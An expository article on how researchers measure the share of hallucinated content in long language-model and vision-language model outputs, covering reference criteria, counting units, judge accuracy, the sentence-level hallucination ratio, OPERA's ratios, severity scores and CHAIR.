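# Measuring the share of hallucinated content in long model descriptions

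## What a hallucination percentage measures

A hallucination percentage is the share of a language model's output that a checker finds to be false or unsupported. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write just as fluently when the content has no basis, and researchers call this baseless content "hallucination". The percentage usually describes long output, such as a biography, a paragraph about a photograph or a summary of a hospital stay.

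Developers use these figures to compare models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the safety document for a new set of ChatGPT models, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol makes roughly 60% fewer factual errors than the old default model. Buyers tend to see the results as a ranking. For example, Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, reported benchmarks on which Google's model was the least likely to hallucinate. A hospital choosing a summarizer would struggle to infer from such a ranking that the top model will make the fewest mistakes in its own work, because published hallucination rates vary widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarization, cites rates from 1.47% to 61.6%.

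Researchers who develop ways of training or prompting a model to hallucinate less treat a lower percentage as evidence that their method works. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five such methods and tested them all on one benchmark. They found no substantial gain from any of them over the model they started with. Changing the source of evidence or the judge moved the scores more than any method did.

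Hallucination is simple to measure in short answers. Each factual question in the SimpleQA test has one right answer, so every reply is right, wrong or a refusal. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that the model o4-mini got 75% of these questions wrong, and treats this error rate as the model's hallucination rate.

A single pass-or-fail mark does not suit a biography. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had three commercial systems write short biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. The texts averaged 6 to 10 sentences and 26 to 41 separate facts, depending on the system. ChatGPT averaged 4.4 facts per sentence, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A strict pass-or-fail mark would give zero to a biography with two thirds of its facts supported and also to one with only a tenth supported. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal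 Large Language Models* (2026) uses a yes-or-no mark for each response, but acknowledges that the resulting rate is coarse and does not locate the error.

### Contradicted, absent but true, absent and false

Judging whether a statement is hallucinated requires comparing it to a reference, which may be the image, human annotations of the image, a source document, an encyclopedia, or a page of search results. A sentence from 2020 shows three ways a statement can fail to match its reference.

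Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One article was about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had just picked to run for mayor of London. An early GPT model summarized it as the bid of "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" to become Labour's candidate in the 2016 election. The part about Labour contradicts the article, which names Labour's Sadiq Khan as Goldsmith's likely rival. The name "Goldwin" does not appear in the article and is false, because no Conservative MP had that name. The year 2016 does not appear in the article either, but it is correct.

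Maynez and colleagues called a hallucination intrinsic when it misrepresents material from the document and extrinsic when it adds material from outside. Over 90% of the extrinsic additions in their sample of output from 2020 models were wrong, so it made little difference whether the true ones counted as hallucinations. That choice matters more as models get more right from memory, because more of their additions will be true.

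Two criteria for hallucination are in use. Under the faithfulness criterion, a statement counts as hallucinated if the reference does not support it, even if it is true. Under the correctness criterion, it counts only if the reference contradicts it or it is false. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) sets out the distinction formally and tests it on question answering. According to the paper, the criteria disagree about true details that the reference does not support, such as "2016", which count as hallucinations only under the faithfulness criterion.

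Image researchers often apply the faithfulness criterion. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, told annotators to mark any factual claim that the image cannot verify. A caption that correctly gives the year a tower opened would therefore count against the model, though hedged wording such as "it looks like" would not.

A claim labeled as a hallucination may be unverified rather than false. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) checks each medical claim against a supplied reference and, if the reference doesn't settle it, against 346,691 passages from medical texts. It labels a claim "fabrication" if neither source settles it, though some of these claims may be true but missing from both sources. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) would label a claim unknown if nobody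 can evaluate it, and would not automatically count it as a hallucination.

The three cases also assume that the reference is right. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and then, when asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. The answer is true but contradicts the passage. Evaluators therefore have to decide in advance whether to check answers against the passage or against facts about the world. The choice depends on the task, since a summary should follow its document, while an answer to a general question should follow the facts. Some researchers define hallucination more narrowly. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses the word only for a mismatch with the evidence the model was supposed to use, and treats errors about the world as a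 separate problem of factuality.

### Five steps from text to percentage

The procedure is much the same everywhere. Researchers have a model generate texts (the describing model, when the texts describe images), split each text into units, choose a reference, have a judge label every unit as hallucinated or not, and divide:

hallucination rate = flagged units / checked units

The judge may be a person or another model. When the units are claims (short statements that each carry one piece of information), many papers instead report factual precision, the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims checked. A factual precision of 58% is a claim-level hallucination rate of 42%. Each step involves a choice that readers can't see from the final percentage.

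A hallucination percentage depends partly on which prompts the model is given and which it declines to answer. In the biographies that Min and colleagues collected, ChatGPT's factual precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure, so the choice of people alone could put the overall score almost anywhere in that range. OpenAI tests its models on fact-heavy conversations, on conversations that users had flagged for errors, and on hard medical, legal and financial prompts, and warns that the resulting rates do not describe everyday use. The biography score also excludes the 14.2% of biographies that ChatGPT declined to write, which presumably makes ChatGPT look more accurate.

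A hallucination percentage depends on how the text is split. Suppose a caption reads "A brown dog sleeps on a red sofa", but the sofa in the picture is blue. If we count sentences, the hallucination rate is one out of one, or 100%. If we count claims (there is a dog, it is brown, it is asleep, it is on a sofa, the sofa is red), the rate is one out of five, or 20%. Image researchers often count sentences, which gives the sentence-level hallucination ratio. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) counts words, and the stretches of text that contain at least one hallucinated word.

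Letting annotators choose the unit does not help. Mickus and colleagues let annotators mark any span. For a two-sentence French answer about a black sheep that was supposedly grazing, one annotator marked four spans, another marked two, and a third marked the entire answer as a single span.

The largest unit in common use is the whole response. OpenAI (2026) defines the "response-level hallucination rate" for its GPT-6 Astra model as the share of responses with any error. Models can rank differently on this measure than on the share of claims that are incorrect. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares four models. In it, o3 had slightly fewer incorrect claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%) but more responses with a major incorrect claim (22.0% against 20.6%). The gap in claims is tiny, and the response figure counts only major errors, so the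 reversal may reflect severity as well as the unit.

Min and colleagues argue that a statement should be judged supported or unsupported relative to a source its readers trust, and they chose Wikipedia. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, factual precision dropped by about twenty points for the methods that wrote at length, and the ranking of the methods changed. A true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search finds no support for it.

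**Labeling.** Whether content is labeled a hallucination depends on whether the criterion is faithfulness or correctness, who or what the judge is, and what the judge can see. OpenAI uses a model with web access. In *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the judge that grades severity reads the prompt and the response but never sees the image. It works from the stated premise that the content in question is missing from the image. It grades each response on a five-level scale, and responses at level 3 or above count as hallucinated. A cutoff at level 4 would have given the same rate or a lower one.

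The choice of denominator can greatly change a hallucination rate, and it deserves more scrutiny than it gets. Min and colleagues also tested PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web before it writes. Among all their labels for it, 64.9% were "supported", 11.1% "not supported" and 14.8% "irrelevant", with refusals making up the rest. Their score keeps the irrelevant facts in the denominator but gives no credit for them, which yields a factual precision of 71.5% and so a hallucination rate of 28.5%. Excluding the irrelevant facts gives 11.1 / (64.9 + 11.1), or 14.6%, about half the original rate from the same labels.

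A researcher can divide the number of hallucinated units in all texts by the total number of units, or calculate a rate for each text and take the mean. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* uses the mean, which gives a text with three claims as much weight as a text with thirty.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge can miss a hallucinated sentence or flag a correct one. Suppose a describing model has written 100 sentences and we know which of them are hallucinated, which we almost never do in practice. The numbers below are invented.

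| | Truly hallucinated | Truly correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| Judge leaves it unflagged | 6 | 63 | 69 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of hallucinated sentences that the judge flags (24 of 30, or 80%). Specificity is the share of correct sentences that the judge leaves alone (63 of 70, or 90%). The judge's precision is the share of its flags that are right (24 of 31, or 77%), whereas factual precision describes the text, not the judge. Papers differ on which case they count as positive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) counts a correct answer as positive, so its sensitivity concerns correct answers and its specificity concerns incorrect ones.

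This judge reports a hallucination rate of 31%, close to the true rate of 30%, only because its seven false alarms happen to nearly offset its six misses. If the same judge is given 100 sentences from a better model, with only 10 hallucinated, it will on average flag 8 of those and 9 of the 90 correct ones, and so report 17% when the true rate is 10%. Its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, but its precision has fallen to 8 of 17, or 47%. For reasons like this, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against treating raw judge scores as unbiased estimates and recommends that evaluators publish measures of the judge's quality with the result.

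A further statistic, Cohen's kappa, measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would give:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, the judge's labels match the true labels on 87 of 100 sentences. If 31% and 30% of sentences were flagged at random, the two sets of labels would match on 0.31 × 0.30 + 0.69 × 0.70 = 57.6% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.87 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576), or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The correction for chance matters because a judge that never flagged anything would still match the true labels on 70 sentences, but its kappa would be 0.

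Studies still commonly validate a judge by its plain agreement with human labels. *HALP* (2026), which tries to predict hallucinations before a model has written anything, reports that its GPT-4 judge matched the consensus of three human experts on 97% of a sample of 200 cases. The judge may be nearly perfect, but the agreement figure alone doesn't establish that. In four of the study's application domains the hallucination rate was under 8%, and on answers like those a judge that flagged nothing would score above 92%.

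Amatya and colleagues give a fuller account of their own judge, VeriScore, a program that extracts claims and checks each against ten web search results. Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Its verdicts matched their consensus on 84% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.65. Where the two researchers agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Both researchers considered the other 35% of the rejected claims supported, so the hallucination rates VeriScore produces are probably too high.

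## The share of hallucinated sentences in image descriptions

The sentence-level hallucination ratio (SHR) is the share of sentences in a set of image descriptions that are hallucinated. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Beyond Hallucinations* to test a way of training vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. POPE, a common test at the time, consisted of yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in the image, with the objects drawn from 80 categories. A model could pass that test and still describe a dog's color or actions incorrectly.

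### The images, the judge and the formula

Zhao and colleagues picked 200 photographs at random from Visual Genome, a collection of over 100,000 images. People have drawn boxes around parts of each image and written a short description of what each box contains. The average image has 21 labeled objects, 18 attributes and 18 relationships between objects. The describing model receives each photograph with the instruction "Describe this image in detail."

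GPT-4 judges the sentences without access to the photograph. Its prompt contains the coordinates of each box, the human description of what is inside (for example, "woman holding a white bag"), and the numbered sentences to check. Because the Visual Genome descriptions leave a lot out, the researchers also wrote extra facts about each image by hand and gave those to GPT-4.

The prompt tells GPT-4 to treat the region descriptions as the truth about the image. GPT-4 then labels each sentence "hallucination", "correct" or "cannot judge" and gives a reason. The third label is for things that the region descriptions can't confirm or refute, such as atmosphere, style or emotion.

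The ratio adds up the counts from all the images before dividing:

SHR = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N)

Here N is the number of images, h_i is the number of hallucinated sentences in the description of image i, and s_i is the total number of sentences in that description. The paper's text swaps the definitions of h_i and s_i, which would make every ratio 100% or more. The paper's project page, OpenDataLab's *Beyond Hallucinations*, correctly gives the ratio as hallucinated sentences divided by all sentences.

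The denominator includes every sentence, so a sentence that GPT-4 cannot judge lowers the ratio as much as a correct one. A model that ends each description with a remark about the mood of the scene will therefore score better than one that gives only the facts.

### Six sentences about a ski slope

The paper prints GPT-4's verdicts on a six-sentence description of some skiers. The example comes from when Zhao and colleagues built their training data, not from the SHR test. GPT-4 got almost the same instructions in both, but for the training data it worked from the Visual Genome annotations alone and also rewrote the sentences it rejected.

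| What the sentence claims | GPT-4's label | GPT-4's reason |
|---|---|---|
| A group of people are skiing down a snowy slope | Correct | The annotations mention four skiers on a snowy hill |
| They all wear ski gear, including helmets and goggles | Correct | The annotations include ski gear |
| One person stands at the top while the others ski down | Hallucination | No annotation mentions one person at the top |
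| Snow covers the slope and there are trees behind | Hallucination | No annotation mentions trees or a snow-covered slope |
| The sky is blue with some clouds | Hallucination | No annotation mentions the sky or clouds |
| The mood is one of excitement and adventure | Correct | The mood is adventurous |

GPT-4 labels three of the six sentences as hallucinations, so the ratio is 50%. Its reason each time is that the annotations don't mention the content, and it never cites an annotation that contradicts the sentence. But people who label a ski photograph may well not bother to draw a box around the sky.

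If the photograph does show trees behind a snowy slope, the fourth sentence is correct and the ratio should be 2/6, or 33%. If it also shows a blue sky with clouds, the ratio should be 1/6, or 17%. If it also shows one skier standing at the top with a pole while the others ski down, the description has no hallucinations. The ratio from GPT-4 would be 50% in all of these cases, because its input annotations would be the same.

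The labels have other problems. GPT-4 accepts the first sentence because the annotations mention a snowy hill, but rejects the fourth partly because no annotation mentions snow covering the slope. It also labels the sentence about mood correct, although the prompt offers "cannot judge" for this kind of statement. Either label gives the same ratio, but leaving the sentence out would change it to 3/5, or 60%.

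GPT-4 may also have missed an error. According to one annotation, people are posing for the picture, which is hard to reconcile with a group skiing down a slope. If the first and third sentences are false and the trees and sky are real, the true ratio is 33%, and GPT-4 caught only one of the two false sentences.

In the rewritten description, GPT-4 replaced the sentence about trees with one about four skiers on a snowy hill, and the sentence about the sky with another mention of helmets, goggles and ski poles. Zhao and colleagues then trained models to prefer descriptions like this one to the originals. A model trained this way can learn to stop mentioning things that annotators tend to skip, which would lower its SHR even if those things were really in the image.

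The paper's example of an actual SHR evaluation has the same weakness. A model describes a city street in four sentences, and GPT-4 labels two of them hallucinations, again giving 50%. It rejects the first sentence because the annotations mention neither bicycles nor a "bustling" street, and the fourth because they mention no bicycles. If the annotators overlooked some bicycles, that one omission explains most of GPT-4's objections. GPT-4 also accepts a sentence about a woman in a white dress because the annotations mention a woman walking, without addressing the dress.

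### The 2023 results

Zhao and colleagues measured the share of hallucinated sentences in descriptions from three open models of the time, before and after applying their training method. The method uses pairs of descriptions of the same image, one hallucinated and one corrected, and makes the model more likely to produce the corrected version than the hallucinated one.

| Model | SHR before training | SHR after training | Fall in points |
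|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (7 billion parameters) | 47.3% | 44.4% | 2.9 |
| InstructBLIP (13 billion) | 51.2% | 49.1% | 2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion) | 36.7% | 34.0% | 2.7 |

The paper calls the first figure "rather alarming" because it means that nearly half of MiniGPT-4's sentences contained a hallucination. These results are for small models from 2023 and don't show how often current models hallucinate.

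The falls are small in absolute terms. Descriptions in the sample that the researchers checked by hand had about four sentences each, which suggests roughly 830 sentences for 200 images. A fall of 2.9 points would be about 24 of those sentences. The paper's results table gives no margins of error.

The same training seemed to work far better on POPE, but much of the gain came from MiniGPT-4 learning to say "no". Before the training, it answered "yes" to nearly 99% of questions about randomly chosen objects and got 51% right. Afterwards, its accuracy was 86%. Learning to say "no" does little to help a model write a description from scratch, so SHR is a more realistic measure of what the training achieved.

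### How often GPT-4 was right

Zhao and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 sometimes misjudged sentences because the Visual Genome annotations were incomplete, so they added facts by hand. To see whether this helped, they checked GPT-4's labels on all three models' descriptions of 20 images, about 250 sentences in total. GPT-4's accuracy was 88.30% without the added facts (about 29 wrong labels) and 95.84% with them (about 10).

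| GPT-4's label | Precision without added facts | Recall without added facts | Precision with added facts | Recall with added facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 88.81% | 89.43% | 97.76% | 92.25% |
| Correct | 86.99% | 87.70% | 92.60% | 97.56% |

Recall for the label "correct" is GPT-4's specificity. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Without the facts, GPT-4 failed to recognize about 12% of the correct sentences as correct, and with them only about 2%. The share of hallucinations it missed fell less, from about 11% to 8%. With the facts, GPT-4 misses more hallucinated sentences than it wrongly flags correct ones, so the raw ratio should be slightly too low.

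This is a good result for a judge that can't see the picture, but the check may make the judge look better than it is. The researchers added facts after seeing GPT-4 make mistakes, then tested it on descriptions by the same three models the paper evaluates. If they chose the facts with those models' sentences in mind, the facts will help less when a new model mentions a detail they don't cover. A more capable model is likely to do this more often, since it will notice more small details in a photograph.

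In a later comparison, GPT-4's figures were higher than those of human judges, the opposite of the table's result. *Mirage in the Eyes* (2025) is about altering images so that models hallucinate more, but it also reports results for unaltered images. Two human experts marked the hallucinated parts of descriptions that GPT-4 had also judged. GPT-4's prompt included Zhao and colleagues' annotations and added facts. For MiniGPT-4, the average share of hallucinated sentences was 49.3% according to the experts and 54.4% according to GPT-4. For LLaVA-1.5, the figures were 42.4% and 45.2%.

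If we take the experts as correct, GPT-4 counted too many hallucinations here, by about three to five percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to the limited scope of the annotations, the same problem as in the ski-slope example. The gap is at least as large as the improvements that Zhao and colleagues reported from training. The comparison covers only the totals, so it doesn't show how often the experts and GPT-4 flagged the same sentences.

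### OPERA's sentence and word ratios

Many later papers use a version of the test from Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *OPERA*. OPERA is a method for choosing each next word as a model writes. It penalizes candidate texts in which the model leans too heavily on a few of its own earlier words and neglects the image, and if necessary it goes back and picks a different word. Huang and colleagues kept Zhao and colleagues' general procedure but reported six figures:

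- sentences per image and words per image, which show how detailed the descriptions are
- hallucinated sentences per image and hallucinated words per image
- the ratio of hallucinated sentences (HSR) and the ratio of hallucinated words (HWR)

The counts per image are useful because a ratio alone doesn't show whether a model makes fewer errors or adds more correct sentences. If two of a description's four sentences are hallucinated, the ratio is 50%. Adding four correct sentences lowers it to 25%, but the description still contains two hallucinated sentences.

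HSR looks like SHR, but Huang and colleagues define it as an average over images, whereas SHR pools all the sentences:

HSR = (h₁/s₁ + h₂/s₂ + … + h_N/s_N) / N

Huang and colleagues also added a line to the judge's prompt telling GPT-4 to watch for claims that are inconsistent with the descriptions, especially claims that something exists when it is "not present in the descriptions". This makes the weakness in the ski-slope example an explicit rule, since GPT-4 must now count trees that no annotator mentioned as hallucinations. They call their evaluation "quite strict" because GPT-4 rejects a sentence for any departure from the annotations in quantity, color, location, activity or direction.

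The word ratio is probably no finer a measurement than the sentence ratio, because the prompt asks GPT-4 to judge each sentence and never asks it to mark individual words. *Mirage in the Eyes* uses the same six figures, and in its results the word count seems to include every word of a rejected sentence. For LLaVA-1.5 on unaltered images, GPT-4 found 2.27 hallucinated sentences and 42.77 hallucinated words per image, or about 19 words per hallucinated sentence. LLaVA-1.5's sentences averaged about 18 words overall (90.27 words in 5.09 sentences). If only the false words counted, there would be far fewer than 18 per hallucinated sentence.

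On this reading, "A brown dog sleeps on a red sofa" counts as eight hallucinated words if the sofa is blue, although only "red" is wrong. HWR is then mostly HSR with more weight on long sentences. For LLaVA-1.5, the two ratios were 48.1% and 45.2%.

Huang and colleagues report that OPERA beat the simplest way of choosing words by about 30.4% on the ratio of hallucinated sentences. They don't say whether this is a relative change or a difference in percentage points. Starting from a ratio of 45%, a relative fall of 30.4% would give about 31%, while a fall of 30.4 points would give about 15%. The relative reading seems more likely.

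### The measure in later papers

Papers from 2025 still use the test in much the same form as Zhao and Huang and their colleagues did. In *Watch Closely*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2025) had three models describe 200 Visual Genome images, used GPT-4 as the judge and reported the same six measures as OPERA. Their method for reducing hallucinations reduced the ratio of hallucinated sentences by 12.9% compared with VCD, an earlier method, and the ratio of hallucinated words by 18.3% compared with OPERA. Like Zhao and colleagues, they say they use the test because the standard measures only check whether objects exist, and miss errors about how objects relate to each other or where they are.

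Other researchers keep the original SHR but add a check on the quality of the writing. Huo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Introspective Decoding*, report SHR next to the number of words and sentences per image and a measure called n-gram fluency. An n-gram is a run of n words, and Zhao and colleagues define the fluency of a text as

n-gram fluency = number of different n-grams / number of all n-grams

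The text "a dog a dog a dog" has two distinct words out of six, so its 1-gram fluency is 33%. A low value means the model repeats itself.

Repetition matters because it can improve a model's SHR. A model that writes the same true sentence ten times gets an SHR of 0%. Training against hallucination can push a model toward repetition. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, where the rejected and preferred descriptions differed in style, MiniGPT-4's 1-gram fluency dropped from 60.0% to 17.9% after training. Models trained this way eventually lost the ability to answer questions and just repeated a word or sentence.

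Huo and colleagues found that their method had the lowest SHR on all four models they tested, though plain random sampling of words gave slightly higher 1-gram fluency and longer descriptions. OPERA produced fewer words and sentences, and VCD produced less fluent text. *Towards Robust Multimodal Learning in the Open World* (2025), a thesis, reports the same method with the same combination of SHR, fluency and length.

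The settings used to generate the descriptions can matter more than the method under test. *Mirage in the Eyes* reports results for two common ways of choosing words: greedy search, which always takes the most probable next word, and nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most probable ones. The table shows the ratio of hallucinated sentences on unaltered images.

| Model | Greedy search | Nucleus sampling |
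|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 68.1% | 49.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 54.4% | 54.0% |
| Shikra | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.2% | 48.0% |

With greedy search, InstructBLIP has by far the highest share of hallucinated sentences of the four models, but with nucleus sampling MiniGPT-4 has the highest. InstructBLIP's change may be partly due to sentence length, since it wrote sentences of about 31 words with greedy search and 18 with nucleus sampling, and a longer sentence has more chances to include an error. The shares for the other three models differed by less than three points between the two methods.

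LLaVA-1.5 has a ratio of 36.7% in Zhao and colleagues' paper and 45% to 48% here. Zhao and colleagues used beam search (a third way of choosing words, which keeps several candidate texts and picks the best), gave the judge a more lenient prompt and pooled the counts. Any of these could have contributed to the difference, so ratios from different papers shouldn't be compared, even for the same model.

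### Scores for severity

SHR counts a sentence with the wrong shade of blue the same as one with an invented person. Several researchers have replaced the yes-or-no label with a grade. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) has GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, score each sentence from 1 (entirely wrong or irrelevant) to 4 (completely accurate), name the type of error, and write a corrected version. The paper does this to produce training data, so it doesn't report the scores as a hallucination rate.

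*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* does turn severity into a rate, and confusingly calls it the Structured Hallucination Rate, which has the same initials as the sentence-level ratio. A GPT-based judge splits the response into claims and gives each claim c_i a severity s(c_i) between 0 and 1. The score for a response with n claims is the mean:

Structured Hallucination Rate = (s(c₁) + s(c₂) + … + s(c_n)) / n

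Suppose the judge gives the wrong sofa color in the caption about the dog a severity of 0.3 (an invented number). The Structured Hallucination Rate is then 0.3/5, or 6%. Counting false claims would give 20%, and counting hallucinated sentences would give 100%. A reader who sees "SHR" in a paper from 2026 therefore needs to check which measure it is.

The paper also includes a version that weights each image by risk on a scale from 1 to 5, so an error on a medical image can count up to five times as much as one on a harmless snapshot. In the paper's comparison of measures, Google's Gemini looked worse when each response got a single yes-or-no mark, because longer responses are more likely to contain something that triggers the mark. On the claim-level measures, Gemini wasn't substantially more prone to fabrication than GPT.

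When a severity score is averaged only over errors, an additional minor error can lower it. *Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) rates errors as minor (1), moderate (2) or major (3) and takes the mean over the errors found in a response. A response with one major error scores 3. Adding a minor error lowers the score to (3 + 1)/2 = 2, although the response is now worse. The Structured Hallucination Rate is less prone to this problem because its denominator also includes correct claims, but a mildly wrong claim can still lower the average of a response that is already bad.

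Alqahtani and colleagues use the severity score only in training, to make the model separate good and bad responses more sharply when the errors are serious. They evaluate the results with other measures, including the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image. The best version of their method lowered this share from 15.7% to 10.4% for LLaVA-1.5, but it also lowered a score for how much of the image the descriptions cover, from 51.7 to 49.6. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model saying less, which SHR alone would not show.

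### Judges that see the image

The obvious remedy for incomplete annotations is a judge that looks at the photograph, which models have been able to do since GPT-4V. Alongside their six figures, Huang and colleagues showed GPT-4V 500 images, each with two competing descriptions, and asked for scores up to 10 for accuracy and for detail. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) uses the same two criteria on 50 images, as supporting evidence rather than a main benchmark.

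GPT-4V can see whether there are trees behind the skiers, but an accuracy score of 7 out of 10 doesn't tell us how many sentences are wrong. The score may also depend on things other than accuracy. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) used GPT-4o, a later model that accepts images, to rate descriptions of 50 photographs on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers noticed that a rival method called PAI often repeated content, which inflated its scores for both hallucination and detail, so they added a third score for fluency. Users of SHR reported n-gram fluency for the same reason, so a check on repetition is still needed when the judge has access to the image.

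*SAVAA* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini as a judge. The judge receives the photograph, the question and the response, and lists every hallucinated noun, adjective, verb and number, so the errors can be counted. For the brown dog on the blue sofa, it should list only "red". This makes SAVAA's measure truly word-level, which OPERA's probably isn't.

*SAVAA* also changes what counts as a hallucination. An object counts only if the image provides strong evidence that it isn't there, an attribute only if the image contradicts it with high confidence, and an action only if it is clearly incompatible with what the image shows. The judge therefore needs evidence against the description, whereas OPERA's prompt treats content as wrong unless an annotation supports it. If no annotator had mentioned the trees in the ski description, they would count as hallucinated under OPERA's rule even if they were in plain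 view. Under *SAVAA*'s rule, they would count only if the photograph clearly had no trees, so a vague shape in the background that could be trees would be enough to keep them from counting.

A judge doesn't need to see the image when the researchers know in advance what is missing from it. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* uses images in which the thing the prompt asks about is deliberately absent, blank or unreadable, so any definite answer about it is a hallucination. The paper computes its hallucination rate with fixed rules, which the researchers adjusted after reading responses by hand, and uses GPT-4o-mini separately to grade severity. This design avoids the gaps in the annotations, but it works only for questions about a single planned target, so it can't score a free description of a ski slope, where the model chooses what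 to mention.

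## How the unit, the averaging and the length change the figure

The same errors in the same text can give a hallucination rate of 3%, 9% or 60%, depending on whether researchers count claims, sentences or whole descriptions. Suppose each claim is wrong with probability p, regardless of the other claims. A sentence with k claims has no error only if all k are right, and the probability of that is (1 − p)^k. A perfect judge would therefore flag the sentence with probability

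1 − (1 − p)^k

The same formula gives the probability that a whole description has an error when k is the number of claims in it. The table below assumes ten sentences with three claims each, so k is 3 for a sentence and 30 for the description.

| Claims that are wrong | Sentences with an error | Descriptions with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 26% |
| 1.5% | 4.4% | 36% |
| 3% | 8.7% | 60% |
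| 10% | 27.1% | 96% |
| 20% | 48.8% | 99.9% |

A developer who halves the share of wrong claims from 3% to 1.5% could report a fall of 1.5, 4.3 or 23 percentage points, depending on the unit. The share of flawed descriptions is also nearly useless for comparing weak models, because a model that gets 20% of its claims wrong and one that gets 10% wrong both make an error in almost every description.

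The formula can also be used to estimate the share of wrong claims from the share of sentences that contain hallucinations. Zhao and colleagues found hallucinations in 47.3% of MiniGPT-4's sentences. If every sentence had three claims, about 19% of the claims would be wrong. With five claims per sentence, it would be about 12%.

### Errors come in clusters

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they aren't. A model that mistakes a kitchen for a laboratory will probably misdescribe the bottles and the people in it too. Errors therefore cluster in some descriptions while others have none, so fewer descriptions contain at least one error than the formula predicts.

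Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) found in *RLHF-V* that GPT-4V's errors were concentrated in fewer responses than those of their own model, also called RLHF-V, which they had trained on human corrections of hallucinated passages. Annotators marked the hallucinated segments in both models' responses to 146 prompts, some asking for long descriptions and some for short answers. GPT-4V made errors in 67 responses (45.9%), and the worst 31 or so contained 75% of all its errors. RLHF-V made errors in 81 responses, and the worst 52 or so contained 75% of its errors.

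A model scores better on any measure that counts flawed responses if its errors cluster in the same responses. GPT-4V and RLHF-V made object errors in about the same share of responses (22.6% and 21.9%), and GPT-4V made position errors in more of them (12.3% against 7.5%). GPT-4V still had fewer flawed responses overall, which Yu and colleagues attribute to its different kinds of error often occurring in the same response. Such a model would suit someone who discards every flawed description, but the total number of errors would matter more to someone who has to correct them one by one.

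One cause of clustering is that models fill in what usually goes with a scene. Yu and colleagues took the ten most common objects in pictures of living rooms, such as books, chairs and remote controls. LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate for these objects was 25.2% across all the test images but 41.8% in living rooms. For GPT-4V, the rate rose from 8.2% to 19.4%. To show how confidently models describe things that aren't there, the paper prints LLaVA-RLHF's description of a picture of a small black dog watching television. The model added two people, two remote controls, a chair and a bowl.

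Errors in text-only answers also cluster. In the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues checked, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. If errors were independent and every sentence had the average 4.4 facts, that share would be at least 53% for both well-known and obscure people. Variation in sentence length may explain some of the gap, since a sentence with a single fact can't be mixed.

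Clustering, where several sentences describe the same image, also makes a rate less certain. Zhao and colleagues' test has roughly 830 sentences per model, but they cover only 200 images. For a rate of 47%, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) would be about 1.7 percentage points if the sentences were independent. If sentences about the same image had a correlation of 0.2 (an invented value), it would be about 2.2 points. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole images instead of single sentences when they calculate the margin of error.

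### CHAIR's two percentages

CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, produces two hallucination rates from the same captions. The name stands for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), the paper behind the POPE test, gives the formulas:

CHAIR_I = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

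CHAIR_S = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

The I in CHAIR_I stands for "instance". The S in CHAIR_S stands for "sentence" because captions in 2018 were usually one sentence long. For today's long descriptions, CHAIR_S is the share of whole descriptions with at least one false object, so it isn't comparable with the sentence-level hallucination ratio (SHR).

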